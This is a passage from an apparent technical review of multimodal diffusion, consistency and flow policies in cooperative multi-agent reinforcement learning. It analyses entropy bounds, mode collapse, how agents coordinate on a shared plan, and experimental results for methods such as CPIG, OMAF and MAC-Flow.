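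| Method | Survival | Success | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 97% | 48% | 0.072 |
| HAPPO | 87% | 53% | 0.104 |
| HASAC | 86% | 51% | 0.078 |
| HA-DiPO | 100% | 94% | 0.048 |

The gap in success is large compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 7 percentage points for HA-DiPO and 11 for HASAC). Li, Xiao and colleagues treat HASAC as the Gaussian version of their method because it has the same kind of objective and also updates agents in turn. They gave all methods the same observations, rewards and low-level controllers.

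A pair of real robots carried a rod straight ahead and around turns, in some trials with an extra load that was absent from training. One robot also carried the rod with a human partner. These were demonstrations with no reported success rates.

It is unclear whether having several peaks in the policy contributed to these results. The method overview includes drawings of distributions with several peaks, but its caption describes them as illustrations of flexibility. Learned policies with two peaks appear only in a separate test, in which a single agent makes a single decision. The reward in that test had equal peaks at −1 and 1, and the actors learned from the known reward without a critic. All three diffusion runs kept both peaks, while the Gaussian runs either settled on one or spread across the low-reward region between them.

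That small test shows that the entropy bound with eight steps can be tight enough to preserve two peaks. The diffusion policies also scored higher, averaging 0.83 on reward plus 0.1 times entropy against 0.65 for the Gaussians, but a well-trained Gaussian could have matched them. By direct calculation, the best possible value is about 0.93, and a Gaussian centered on either peak with a standard deviation of 0.1 would score 0.86. Most of the difference must therefore come from Gaussian runs that got stuck between the peaks.

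For the transport task, Li, Xiao and colleagues plot the critic's values in one state while varying the two robots' forward speeds. The plot has two maxima, one with both robots moving forward and one with a robot reversing so that the pair pivots. They do not plot the actions that the trained policies choose, so this is evidence only about the critic. The policies might need only one peak per command, because the commanded motion already specifies whether the robots should go straight or turn. The evaluation was also deterministic, which suggests that any benefit from having several peaks arose during training.

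### Critic errors and the first reward

All four algorithms rely on the critic, and each can magnify its errors. In DDPL, when η/(1 − γ) = 1, an action's weight is multiplied by 20 if the critic overrates it by 3. In HAQO, if four candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, the critic overrates the chosen action by about one standard deviation of those errors on average. OMAD and HA-DiPO use the critic's slope, which can be wrong even where its values are nearly right, and pass it through every denoising step. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* that maximising value directly makes diffusion policies unstable to train, and they criticise the alternative, approximating the policy's likelihood with Gaussians, as crude and computationally demanding.

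While the critic is flat, DDPL's policy changes only through sampling error. In HAQO, every advantage is zero, so only the uniform loss remains and the policy drifts towards random actions. OMAD and HA-DiPO maximise the entropy bound, which also broadens the policy, up to the level the temperature control allows.

In Reacher4, none of the four methods would therefore concentrate its attempts on a few distinct swings before the first success. None of them adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, which RPG used in its maze to create peaks in the critic's value estimates at that stage.

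## Policies that generate an action in one step

A diffusion policy with 20 denoising steps runs its network 20 times for every action. A team that learns online samples far more actions to train than to act. OMAF, a one-step algorithm for teams, updates its critics on batches of 512 stored transitions and samples 10 joint actions for each transition. Each update therefore takes 5,120 network passes per agent, while a 20-step policy would need 102,400.

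One-step policies generate an action in a single pass, as the amortised actor does. Two kinds, consistency and flow policies, take their structure from diffusion in the hope of keeping its ability to represent action distributions with several peaks.

### CPIG: jumping to the end of the path

Fu and colleagues released Consistency Policy with Intention Guidance (CPIG) in November 2024 and describe it as the first use of consistency policies in MARL.

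A consistency model starts from noisy actions u + τz, where z comes from a standard normal distribution and the noise level τ runs from 0.002 to 80 in CPIG. Instead of a diffusion policy's random steps, it relies on a deterministic path,

du/dτ = −τ × score(u, τ),

which leads from each noisy point to exactly one action. The consistency function f jumps from any point on a path straight to its end. It must therefore return the same action for every point on the same path, a property known as self-consistency.

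Fu and colleagues write the function as

f(o, u, τ) = c_skip(τ) × u + c_out(τ) × F(o, u, τ),

where o is the agent's observation and F is a neural network. At the lowest noise level, c_skip is 1 and c_out is 0, so f returns its input unchanged. Without this condition, a network that always output zero would be perfectly self-consistent.

If the good actions are −0.5 and 0.5 and occur equally often, every path that starts below zero ends at −0.5 and every path that starts above zero ends at 0.5. The ideal f therefore jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at zero.

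Two losses train the policy. One is simply −Q(o, u), averaged over freshly generated actions, so each update moves those actions towards higher values. (The printed loss for the critic compares the value of a fresh action with the reward for the stored one. Taken literally, that would teach the critic nothing about the agent's own choice, so the code presumably uses the stored action.)

The other is the self-reference loss, which imitates past successes:

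1. The algorithm stores observations, actions and the returns R that followed.
2. It keeps the entries in which R is at least the critic's value for the action that the current policy would take.
3. It takes a stored action u, adds the same noise z at two neighbouring levels, and penalises the squared distance between f(o, u + τₙ₊₁z, τₙ₊₁) and f(o, u + τₙz, τₙ). A slowly updated copy of the network computes the second output.

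The imitation is indirect. At the lowest noise level, f returns almost exactly u. At each higher level, f learns to match its output at the level below, so at the top of about 40 levels it also maps a sample of nearly pure noise to a stored action.

### What keeps a second peak alive without an entropy bonus

Neither loss rewards randomness. The Q loss is lowest when every action is at the critic's highest peak, and if two peaks tie, covering both gives the same loss as covering one. The policy can still keep producing actions around a second peak for a while, because each update moves an action only a short way uphill. In the arm example, where the shoulder's values are 10 at −0.5 and 5 at +0.5, an action near +0.5 climbs to +0.5 and stays there.

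The self-reference loss can help because it fits the policy to all retained actions. If two plans have both returned 10, the policy can learn to imitate both. But if the current policy already chooses an action worth 20, the filter discards the plan that returned 10. The loss therefore preserves equally good alternatives better than worse ones that might still lead to higher returns.

If a task gives exactly zero reward until the first success, every stored return before then is 0. If the critic also outputs 0, every past action passes the self-reference loss's filter, and the policy imitates its own earlier behaviour. This may keep the policy broad, but it creates no useful peaks. Performance fell when Fu and colleagues removed the self-reference loss in sparse Navigation, but this could be because the loss had preserved peaks or just because it had made better use of successes.

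Single-agent evidence suggests that raising Q is not enough to make a policy multimodal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when several outcomes are equally rewarding, learned policies often settle on a small subset of them. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (2026) found that, in a test with four goals, a one-step flow policy reached all four with an entropy bonus but only one without it. CPIG also gives its policy a discrete code for the team's situation, which the agent infers from its observations instead of drawing at random.

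### OMAF: one step along a flow

A flow model connects a noise sample and an action by a straight line. A point on the line at time τ is (1 − τ) × action + τ × noise, and its velocity is noise minus action. Flow matching, the usual method, trains a network v to predict the average velocity at each point. To generate an action, the model starts from noise at τ = 1 and follows the velocity backwards in small steps.

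OMAF, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Flowing Faster to Coordinate*, takes the whole journey in one step. Each agent computes

a = tanh(z − v(z, o) − σ(z, o) × ε),

where z and ε are independent standard normal samples. The network outputs both the velocity v and the noise scale σ.

OMAF trains the network only through the critic and a substitute for the log-probability. It doesn't use the flow-matching loss, because it has no examples of good actions to fit. It also evaluates the network only at τ = 1, so nothing forces v to describe a path. The result is in effect an amortised actor with a skip connection and added noise.

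The network is a Transformer, an architecture that uses attention to relate the items in a sequence. Here, however, the only items are one agent's action and observation, so attention cannot relate the agents to one another. Any coordination has to come from training with a shared critic. All actors update together to minimise

α₁ℓ₁ + … + αₙℓₙ − min(Q₁, Q₂),

where ℓᵢ stands in for agent i's log-probability, αᵢ is its temperature, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two estimates of the joint action's value.

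To train its critics, OMAF samples K = 10 joint actions in the next state and weights each by exp(βq), where q is the lower of the critics' two estimates. Suppose q is 20 for one sample and 0 for the other nine. The plain average is 2, but the weighted average is about 9.0 with β = 0.1 and 2.4 with β = 0.01. OMAF also subtracts the temperature-weighted scores before averaging.

This weighting makes value estimates optimistic about future coordination, because a state can keep a high value even if the agents' actions fit together in only a few of the sampled joint actions. It also favours actions that the critics overrate, and taking the lower of their estimates only partly corrects this. On the Ant robot with two agents, using one sample instead of ten substantially reduced performance. As in DDPL, the weights can't restore a peak that the policy has lost.

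### A score that barely rewards randomness

As with diffusion policies, the exact log-probability of an action is intractable, so Li, Li and colleagues replace it with a path score. For one action component, apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, the implemented version is

ℓ = log N(z) + log N(ε) − log(1 − a²),

where N is the standard normal density.

As printed, this expression is a poor substitute for an entropy bonus. The algorithm draws z and ε at random, so the first two terms don't depend on the network's parameters. Only the last term affects the actor's gradient, and it merely discourages actions near the limits of the range.

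The exact density of the path also contains −log σ, which would reward a larger noise scale. Theorem 4 in the paper treats this missing term as a constant, which is correct when σ is fixed, but OMAF's network learns σ.

Restoring the term would still not reward a second peak. The discussion of entropy bounds compared two simple policies, one that chooses between two actions by the sign of z and one that ignores z. Their path densities have the same entropy, although the first policy's actions have 0.69 more entropy. The score neglects the entropy of z given the action, which Theorem 3 assumes is bounded. This entropy is about 0.73 for the two-peak policy and 1.42 for the other. The difference cancels the two-peak policy's advantage in action entropy, so neglecting this quantity removes the whole benefit of the second peak from the score.

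The automatic temperature weakens the term further. OMAF raises α when the average score exceeds a target of 0. The two noise terms average −2.84 per action component, so the score exceeds 0 only if actions typically lie beyond about 97% of their range. Otherwise α keeps falling. If the code follows the printed formulas, OMAF depends mostly on the critic to preserve its peaks, much as CPIG does.

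Two other one-step methods, both for single agents, handle entropy more directly. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) also adds Gaussian noise to a one-step map, but controls the policy's randomness with a bound on its entropy. In *Drift, Then Spread*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) alternate between moving actions towards higher values and spreading them out. They prove that this process converges to the Boltzmann target for a fixed critic, if the network fits each update exactly and the steps become very small.

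### What OMAF's theorems bound

Theorem 1 bounds the KL from OMAF's joint policy to the ideal Boltzmann distribution over joint actions. The bound is

approximation error + (optimisation error + 2 × critic error)/α + 2 × score error.

With α = 0.01, a critic error of 1 contributes 200 by itself. The approximation error can also be impossible to remove, because the proof uses a Boltzmann distribution that generally doesn't factorise. Even a team that commits to one of two equally good, well-separated joint plans has a KL of about 0.69.

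Theorem 2 asks how much OMAF loses by taking one step instead of following the optimal flow. It measures the gap in Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that actions must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound adds three quantities:

- the error in the predicted starting velocity,
- the size of the injected noise, and
- half the bound on how fast the velocity changes along the optimal path, which is large when the path curves.

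If the critic changes smoothly with the action, the loss in return is at most proportional to this sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proportionality constant includes a factor of 100.

The curvature term matters when the action distribution has two peaks. At pure noise, nothing indicates which action a sample will become, so the velocity from flow matching points towards the average of the target actions. If the targets are −0.5 and 0.5, one full step moves every sample to 0, whereas following the path in small steps leads to the two separate actions.

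*One-Step Flow Policy Mirror Descent* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that the squared error of such a step is at most the variance of the target distribution. In the example, the error is 0.5, so its square equals the variance of 0.25, the largest value the bound allows. The paper concludes that one step works well after enough training, when the policy is nearly deterministic. But a team learning online also needs to generate actions with little compute while it is still exploring, when a policy with several peaks would be useful.

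For this flow, Theorem 2 can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however accurate the velocity network is. A different flow could send each noise sample straight to its final action at constant speed, so the curvature term would be zero. But the starting velocity would then have to jump at z = 0, which is hard for a network to learn. Li, Li and colleagues do not specify which flow they mean. OMAF's training can in principle approximate the jump because it adjusts the final action directly.

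### Why a smooth map leaves actions in the gap

A neural network normally computes a continuous function, so as the noise moves from values that lead to one peak to values that lead to the other, the action must cross the gap between them. Fewer samples land in the gap if the network's output changes steeply with the noise there.

For example, suppose the action is Lz, clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5, and any action between −0.4 and 0.4 is a miss. The table shows how often one action misses, and how often five independent agents complete a ten-step manoeuvre without any of them missing.

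| Slope L | Actions in the gap | Five agents avoid it for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1 in 120 million |
| 5 | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 85% |

*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. Its Theorem 1 implies that, if equal shares of the actions lie on either side of the gap, no function of Gaussian noise with the same maximum slope can put fewer actions in the gap. This holds for any number of noise inputs, so OMAF's extra noise doesn't avoid the limit.

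They also calculate the slope needed to reproduce two equal Gaussian peaks exactly. If the peaks are a distance D apart and each has standard deviation s, the slope must be at least

s × exp(D²/(8s²)).

For peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, this slope is about 4.6 when s = 0.2 and about 27,000 when s = 0.1. Exploration rarely needs the precision of s = 0.1. In the example above, a slope of 5 puts 94% of the actions within 0.1 of a peak, compared with about 19% for a Gaussian centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap matters more when many agents must act precisely for many steps.

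The gap also pushes a policy trained only on Q toward dropping a peak. Misses are most common when the crossing is at z = 0, where the noise is densest. Moving the crossing to z = 1 cuts misses by about 40% but leaves only 16% of the actions on the smaller side. An even split between two equally good peaks is therefore unstable in this example unless something else rewards diversity.

Salmona and colleagues observed both failures when they trained image-style generators on two well-separated Gaussian peaks. A variational autoencoder with a fairly gentle slope put many samples between the peaks. A generative adversarial network with a steeper slope avoided the gap but missed parts of the target distribution. When they limited its slope to 1, it concentrated on one peak. A diffusion model reproduced both peaks even though its network had a relatively small slope.

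Taking several steps can produce a steeper function because the slopes of the steps multiply. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) proves that the upper bound on a flow's steepness shrinks as the number of steps falls. If the velocity has a maximum slope of 5, the flow can stretch distances by a factor of at most 6 in one step, about 26 in four steps and about 87 in 20 steps. A one-step network can compensate by learning a steeper function, but Salmona and colleagues found that adversarial networks became more prone to mode collapse as their slopes increased.

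*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) measures this in trained policies by taking two noise samples that lead to different modes, moving from one to the other in 100 small steps, and recording how sharply the behaviour changes where the mode switches. The same test could show how cleanly CPIG and OMAF separate their actions. A Gaussian mixture avoids the problem because it picks a component at random, so it can switch modes without passing through the actions between them.

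One-step policies have an offsetting advantage in training because the critic's gradient passes through only one network evaluation. Li, Li and colleagues found that OMAF performed best on Ant with a single step, although versions with more steps also exceeded a return of 6,500. They suggest that longer chains make the critic's guidance less direct, and Fu and colleagues give a similar explanation for CPIG's advantage over diffusion on some tasks. Simply cutting OMAD to one or two denoising steps, however, made its performance collapse. Ant also has a dense reward, and a good gait may need only one peak in the action distribution, so the OMAF result is weak evidence about whether one step is enough when a team must keep several distinct plans available.

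## Getting agents to choose the same mode

When every agent keeps several plans available, the team must still follow one plan at a time. Agents with factorised policies choose separately, so the extra modes that help the team explore can also cause miscoordination, in which agents carry out parts of different plans.

### The meeting game

Suppose two agents each go left or right, and the team scores 1 if they go the same way and 0 otherwise. If both always go left, they score every time. If each chooses left or right independently with equal probability, they score only half the time.

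If n agents choose independently among m equally likely modes, they all pick a given mode with probability m⁻ⁿ, so they all match on some mode with probability m × m⁻ⁿ = m¹⁻ⁿ. For five agents, that is 1/16 with two modes and 1/256 with four. Agents match more often when the modes have unequal weights. For example, if the modes are left and right and each agent goes left 90% of the time, two agents match in 82% of attempts and five agents in 59%.

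The even split still has some value for exploration. Five agents with evenly split policies all go right together once in 32 attempts on average, whereas a team that has settled on left never does. If going right had a much larger reward that the team hadn't discovered, finding it could justify the mismatches. But a team that used one coin toss for all five agents would try each plan in about half of its attempts and never mismatch.

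### Why learning abandons the even split

Let the first agent go left with probability ½ + x and the second with probability ½ + y. Their expected score is

(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy.

At x = y = 0 the gradient is zero, so exact gradient learning would stay there. But this is a saddle point, because the score rises if both agents lean the same way and falls if they lean opposite ways. The gradient is 2y for x and 2x for y, so each agent moves in the direction its partner leans. With a step size of 0.1, each update increases x + y by 20% and shrinks x − y by 20%. After 22 updates, a team that starts with x = 0.03 and y = −0.01 always goes left, and a team that starts with the signs reversed always goes right.

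An entropy bonus can stop this drift, but the agents then fail to match on some attempts. If the objective adds α times the sum of both agents' entropies, the even split becomes stable once α exceeds 0.5, and the agents match half the time. At α = 0.3, both agents come to favor the same direction, each choosing it about 95% of the time, and they match in 91% of attempts.

In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analyse the XOR game, which pays 1 if two agents choose different actions. Swapping the labels of one agent's actions turns it into the meeting game. They prove that policy-gradient learning with separate policies can reach an optimal plan, and note that the initial policies can determine which one. The result does not extend to agents that share one policy and have no input to tell them apart, because both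 choose the first action with the same probability p. Their actions therefore differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

In a version with four agents, each picks a number from 1 to 4, and the team scores only if all the numbers are different. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 succeed, and separately trained policies always converged to just one of them. In another task, Bridge, two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait for the other. Separate policies reached the best possible return, −0.48, with the same agent always crossing first. In both tasks, the factorised team did well by settling on one solution and giving up the others.

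### When a partner's second mode does harm

Now suppose there is also a safe action that gives the team 0.2 whenever either agent plays it, and that a mismatch between left and right gives a reward of −c. With a partner that splits evenly between left and right, going left earns (1 − c)/2 on average. This is less than 0.2 once c exceeds 0.6, so both agents learn to play safe. If the partner always goes left, going left earns 1 for any c. If the partner goes left with probability q and right otherwise, going left beats the safe action only when q is above (0.2 + c)/(1 + c), which is 0.6 for c = 1.

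In a larger team, the safe action can have the higher expected reward even without any penalty. With five agents, the other four all go left with probability 1/16, so the expected reward for going left is at most about 0.06.

This is relative overgeneralisation, and the randomness comes from the partner's second mode. A partner with a narrow Gaussian would be easier to coordinate with. In the earlier arm example, a second peak in the elbow's policy helped because the shoulder's values still reflected a better plan. In the meeting game, the two plans are equally good, so the second mode only lowers the value of both. Whether a partner's extra modes help therefore depends on how much better the alternative plan is and how much mismatches reduce the reward.

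### What a factorised policy can represent

Composing OMAD's individual policies captures only some multimodal joint distributions, although Li, Zhong and colleagues write that it effectively captures complex ones. If two agents each have a peak at left and another at right, their joint policy has four peaks, one for every combination. That is fine if the agents work on unrelated subtasks and all four combinations are good. In the meeting game, however, the mismatched combinations get half the probability. With n agents, only two of the 2ⁿ joint peaks earn the reward.

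More generally, a factorised policy earns the maximum reward only if every combination of actions it can produce is optimal. In the four-number game, this rules out all randomness, because once three agents have chosen different numbers, only one number is right for the fourth.

The same limit appears in the table of joint probabilities for two agents. If they choose independently, every row of the table is a multiple of the same row, so the table has rank one. *A Cordial Sync* (2020) gives an example where this limits even the final policy. Two teammates play rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that sees their joint policy before it moves. Their best strategy is to both play the same move, choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each. That table has rank three, so independent draws cannot produce it. In a purely cooperative task, where a deterministic joint policy is enough,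 correlated randomness is useful mainly during the search.

OMAD's centralised critic does not remove this limit. The critic can help the team settle on one plan during training, but the agents act without it, so it cannot ensure that they all pick the same plan when they choose at random. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that independent flows lose essential coordination. Their OMAF has the same limit, because its policy is also factorised.

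Agents with factorised policies can still switch plans together if they observe the same cue. For example, if both agents see which landmark is closer, they can go left in some states and right in others without ever mismatching. If agents can see one another's last moves and retry after a failure, they can keep choosing plans at random until they match, then stick to that plan. With two modes, this takes two attempts on average for two agents and 16 for five.

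### One random draw for the whole team

The most direct way to get agents to choose the same mode is to condition them all on a shared latent variable. *MAVEN* (Mahajan et al., 2019) proposed an early version for discrete actions. At the start of each episode, a separate policy samples a latent z based on the initial state. Every agent keeps this z until the episode ends and picks the action with the highest estimated value given z and its own history.

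The policy that draws z learns from each episode's total reward. If the agents have learned to go left for one value of z and right for another, this policy can compare the two plans without noise from episodes in which the agents go in different directions.

However, sharing z does not guarantee that its values lead to different plans. For each value of z, the agents face the meeting game again, and learning drifts to one of the two directions. If both directions are equally likely, two values of z end up with the same plan half the time. MAVEN therefore also maximises the mutual information between z and the team's trajectory, which measures how much the team's behaviour reveals about z. The exact quantity is intractable, so MAVEN, like the later RPG, trains a network q to predict z and maximises the lower bound

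H(z) + average of log q(z | trajectory),

where H(z) is the entropy of z. With two equally likely values, H(z) is ln 2, or 0.69. If both values lead to the same behaviour, q can do no better than assign each a probability of ½, and the bound is at most 0. If the behaviours are easy to tell apart, the bound can approach 0.69.

At execution, every agent must know z. This requires either one broadcast per episode, or both a shared random seed and a shared view of the initial state.

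Mahajan and colleagues compared MAVEN with QMIX, the value-based method it extends. In a ten-step matrix game, QMIX got stuck at a payoff of 10, while MAVEN found the best plan, worth 13. They also tested both methods on a StarCraft task with two corridors leading to the enemy, and blocked the shorter corridor after five million training steps. MAVEN soon switched to the longer one, but QMIX did not recover. These results don't isolate the effect of agreeing on a plan, because conditioning on z also relaxes a restriction in QMIX, which cannot represent tasks where one agent's ranking of actions depends on what the others do.

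*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for continuous actions in which all agents receive the same random signal h. Given h, they act independently, so the joint policy is an average over h of factorised policies. A signal with K values can represent any mixture of K factorised policies, so the meeting game needs only one bit. The agents can compute h from a public seed without exchanging messages, as long as they stay synchronised. The algorithm uses a new h at every step, which keeps the agents matched within a step but could switch them to another plan halfway through a long manoeuvre. MAVEN avoids this switching by drawing its signal only once.

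### Inferring a common intention

CPIG, the consistency-policy method, is designed to get agents to agree without a shared random draw or messages. Each agent encodes its own observation history as a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest of five learned codes. Fu, Zhu and colleagues call these codes intentions, although each summarises an estimate of the global state. The agent's policy takes the code as an extra input. During training, a decoder reconstructs the global state from all the agents' codes, so the encoder learns to extract information about the state from local observations.

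This training objective does not require the agents to infer the same code. It may even favour different codes, because two agents can send the decoder 25 combinations if their codes can differ, but only five if they must match. Suppose two codes correspond to the two plans in the meeting game, and each agent infers the intended one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two agents then match in 82% of attempts and five agents in 59%, the same as with the uneven split above. The agents infer a new code at every step, so if errors are also independent across steps, two agents would stay matched for ten steps in about 14% of attempts.

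Even agents that agree on a code may choose different modes, because each feeds its own noise into its policy and the policy may have two peaks for the same code. The code also depends only on past observations, so the team can't use it to choose randomly between two equally good plans.

Fu, Zhu and colleagues show a run of two-agent HalfCheetah in which the agents' codes agree during three marked stages, but they don't report how often the codes agree overall. In the sparse version of Navigation, removing the codes slowed learning and lowered final performance. Removing them also removed information about past observations, so the codes may have helped as memory rather than by coordinating the agents.

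The description of training contradicts itself. A random mask determines whether the policy receives the code, and the stated probability of receiving it is 0.2 in training and 1 at execution. But this setting is also described as making guided samples more common than unguided ones. Either 0.2 is the probability of hiding the code, or the policy trains mostly without an input that it always receives at execution.

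### Acting in turn

Agents can also coordinate by choosing one after another. An autoregressive policy writes the joint policy as

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Any joint distribution has this form. In the meeting game, the first agent can choose at random and the others can copy it, so all of them match however many there are. The safe action, which gives a reward of 0.2, also becomes less attractive, because an agent that knows its partner went left gets 1 by going left too, rather than an expected (1 − c)/2.

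Fu, Yu and colleagues trained autoregressive policies that found all 24 successful joint actions in the four-number game. In Bridge, when both agents stood at the ends of the bridge, the autoregressive policy had an entropy of 0.74 and separate policies had 0.01, so only the autoregressive one kept both orders of crossing. In a small StarCraft battle, autoregressive agents also learned to attack alternately, so that the enemy kept turning from one to the other and never reached either. Separate policies did not find this strategy.

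An autoregressive policy can still collapse to one plan. Once the second agent always copies the first, the team scores 1 whether the first agent chooses at random or always goes left, so maximizing the reward does not require keeping both plans in use. In Bridge, Fu, Yu and colleagues kept the entropy high by applying a separate policy-gradient update to each initial part of the sequence (the first agent, the first two agents, and so on). Without these separate updates, the entropy fell to 0.02.

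One drawback is that agents must communicate within each time step. Each agent needs to know the choices of those before it, so the last of five agents waits for four decisions. Fu, Yu and colleagues also report that training converges more slowly than with separate policies, particularly in games with many agents.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) keeps the agents' choices simultaneous. It builds a graph whose nodes are the available actions of all agents and whose edges represent learned dependencies, such as two actions that exclude each other. Each agent receives a summary of how its actions interact with the other agents' actions. This can help agents take different roles. But unless the summaries contain a shared random draw, the agents' remaining random choices are still independent.

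The table applies these options to the meeting game with five agents.

| Policy | What the agents need when acting | How often all five match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, settled on one plan | own observations | always, but they never try the other plan |
| Separate, split evenly | own observations | 1 in 16 |
| Shared latent | a broadcast or a common seed | always, if they have learned to respond to it alike |
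| Inferred code, 90% accurate | own observation history | 59% |
| Autoregressive | the earlier agents' actions | always, if the later agents have learned to copy |

### Splitting a joint policy into separate ones

MAC-Flow, which Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) introduced in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, starts from a joint policy and then divides it among the agents. It learns from a fixed dataset of recorded team behaviour, so it doesn't have to discover the good plans itself. Training has two stages:

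1. A flow model learns the distribution of joint actions in the data. It takes noise for all agents, z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and can represent correlated choices.
2. Each agent trains a one-step policy that sees only its own observation and its own noise zᵢ. The loss combines the critic's value with the squared distance between the agent's action and its part of the flow model's joint action.

The second stage is called distillation. Lee, Lee and Zhang prove that the Wasserstein distance between the joint policy and the separate policies is at most the square root of the total squared distance in step 2. If the critic changes smoothly with the actions, this bound also limits the difference in their values. But the guarantee is useful only if the distillation error is small, which isn't possible for correlated plans.

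In the meeting game, left is −1 and right is +1. Suppose the flow model sends both agents right when z₁ + z₂ is positive and left otherwise. The first agent sees only z₁, so the squared error is smallest when it outputs the average of its possible actions given z₁. That average is 2Φ(z₁) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since Φ(z₁) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent's actions spread evenly from −1 to 1, and both peaks disappear. Two such agents come within 0.1 of the same peak in 0.5% of attempts, compared with 50% for independent policies that keep both peaks.

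Using the noise differently doesn't solve the problem. If the agents always choose the same plan as each other, and choose both plans equally often, the total squared error for n agents is at least n − 1. To avoid this error, each agent's own noise would have to determine the whole team's plan, which can't happen because their noises are independent.

Lee, Lee and Zhang demonstrate this failure in an XOR test, where the joint flow reproduced both good combinations but the separate policies collapsed into an almost uniform distribution. The critic can't help the agents choose between the two good combinations in this game either. MAC-Flow's critic follows the individual-global-max principle, under which the best joint action must consist of each agent's individually best action. Fu, Yu and colleagues prove that no such critic can represent the XOR game. If one agent's first action has a higher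 value than its second, the plan that uses the second can't also be optimal. If each agent's two actions have equal values, the critic rates all four combinations as equally good.

When the task has a single best plan, the critic can help the policies find it. Lee, Lee and Zhang show this in what they call a pure coordination game, where separate policies find the best joint action even though it is rare in the data. The reward is the number of agents that choose action 1, so each agent's best action doesn't depend on the other's. The game therefore shows that the critic can correct an unhelpful dataset, but it barely tests coordination.

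Lee, Na and colleagues separate two sources of error in this kind of distillation. One is that the joint flow itself may produce actions between the good combinations, because standard training pairs noise and data at random. Their method, MoSDOT, groups the recorded joint actions into modes and assigns each mode its own region of the noise space. In a landmark task with three agents, this raised the share of the joint model's actions that pointed towards valid targets from 86% to 98%. MoSDOT averaged 82.6 on four datasets from Spread, compared with 65.8 for MAC-Flow, but scored slightly lower on a set of randomised StarCraft battles (11.9 against 13.1).

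The other error remains even if the joint model is perfect. Lee, Na and colleagues call it the strict-product gap and calculate that separate policies for the XOR game earn only ½ if each reproduces its own agent's distribution of actions. Distillation with a squared error may not achieve even that, because of the averaging described above. In their XOR experiment, the separate policies still mixed the two plans when the joint model was cleaner. The agents' actions concentrated on the good combinations only after the agents also received a shared random signal.

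## What the experiments show about returns and exploration

In most published comparisons, teams with multimodal policies earn higher returns than teams with Gaussian ones. The algorithms also differ in other ways, such as how they train their critics and whether they imitate past successes, so higher returns alone do not show that the extra peaks helped. If the peaks help by improving exploration, the advantage should be largest when rewards are sparse, and it should disappear when researchers replace the multimodal policy with a Gaussian one and keep the rest of the algorithm the same.

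### Sparse and dense versions of the same tasks

The experiments on CPIG, the consistency-policy method, compare sparse and dense rewards most directly. Fu and colleagues tested CPIG and six other methods on six tasks with both kinds of reward. Each method had five runs per task, with 2 million steps on the particle tasks and 5 million on the robot tasks. The table compares CPIG's return with the highest return of any other method.

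| Task | CPIG, sparse | Best other, sparse | CPIG, dense | Best other, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 19.3 | 10.4 (HASAC) | −68.1 | −66.7 (HATD3) |
| Reference | 18.1 | 10.4 (HATD3) | −11.9 | −12.6 (HASAC) |
| Reacher4 | 50.0 | 38.9 (HASAC) | −22.1 | −21.8 (HASAC) |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 965 | 805 (HATD3) | 6,955 | 7,541 (HASAC) |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 704 | 622 (HASAC) | 5,693 | 5,535 (HASAC) |
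| Hopper | −4.8 | −16.9 (HASAC) | 3,593 | 3,613 (HASAC) |

CPIG had the highest return on all six sparse-reward tasks but on only two of the dense-reward ones. With sparse rewards, its average return was 291.9, compared with 244.3 for HASAC. With dense rewards, it was 2,689.8, compared with 2,764.4 for HASAC. The paper's headline claim of a 20% improvement comes from the sparse-reward averages. But these averages combine tasks with very different scales, and the two HalfCheetah tasks account for 86% of the gap between CPIG and HASAC. Excluding Hopper, where returns are negative, CPIG's lead over the best other method on each sparse-reward task ranges from 13% on six-agent HalfCheetah to 86% on Navigation.

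The exploration argument predicts this pattern. However, CPIG also has a self-reference loss, which trains agents to imitate past successes and should help most when rewards are rare. Testing HASAC with the same loss would show how much of the lead comes from imitation, but Fu and colleagues did not do this. They also kept the baselines' original hyperparameters, which the developers had presumably chosen for dense rewards.

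The baselines did find the sparse rewards. On Reacher4, HASAC averaged 38.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If that is the spread across the five runs, every run must have found the reward, because a single run stuck at zero would have made the spread far larger. The same reasoning applies to MAPPO, the weakest method on this task, at 24.4 ± 0.5. If each success earns a reward of exactly 50, which would explain CPIG's score of 50.0 ± 0.0, HASAC's teams succeeded in about 78% of their test episodes. CPIG collected the reward more reliably and may have found it sooner, but the Gaussian teams were not permanently stuck at zero, as they would be in the worst case of the 0.45ⁿ bound.

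### How much of the state space teams visit

Higher returns are only indirect evidence of better exploration, so three of the papers also measure where the teams go. In Reacher4, Fu and colleagues report that CPIG covered 83% of the targets during exploration, compared with 62% for HASAC. Their maps of the arm tip's position show CPIG visiting the four targets fairly evenly, while HASAC and MAPPO concentrated on some of them.

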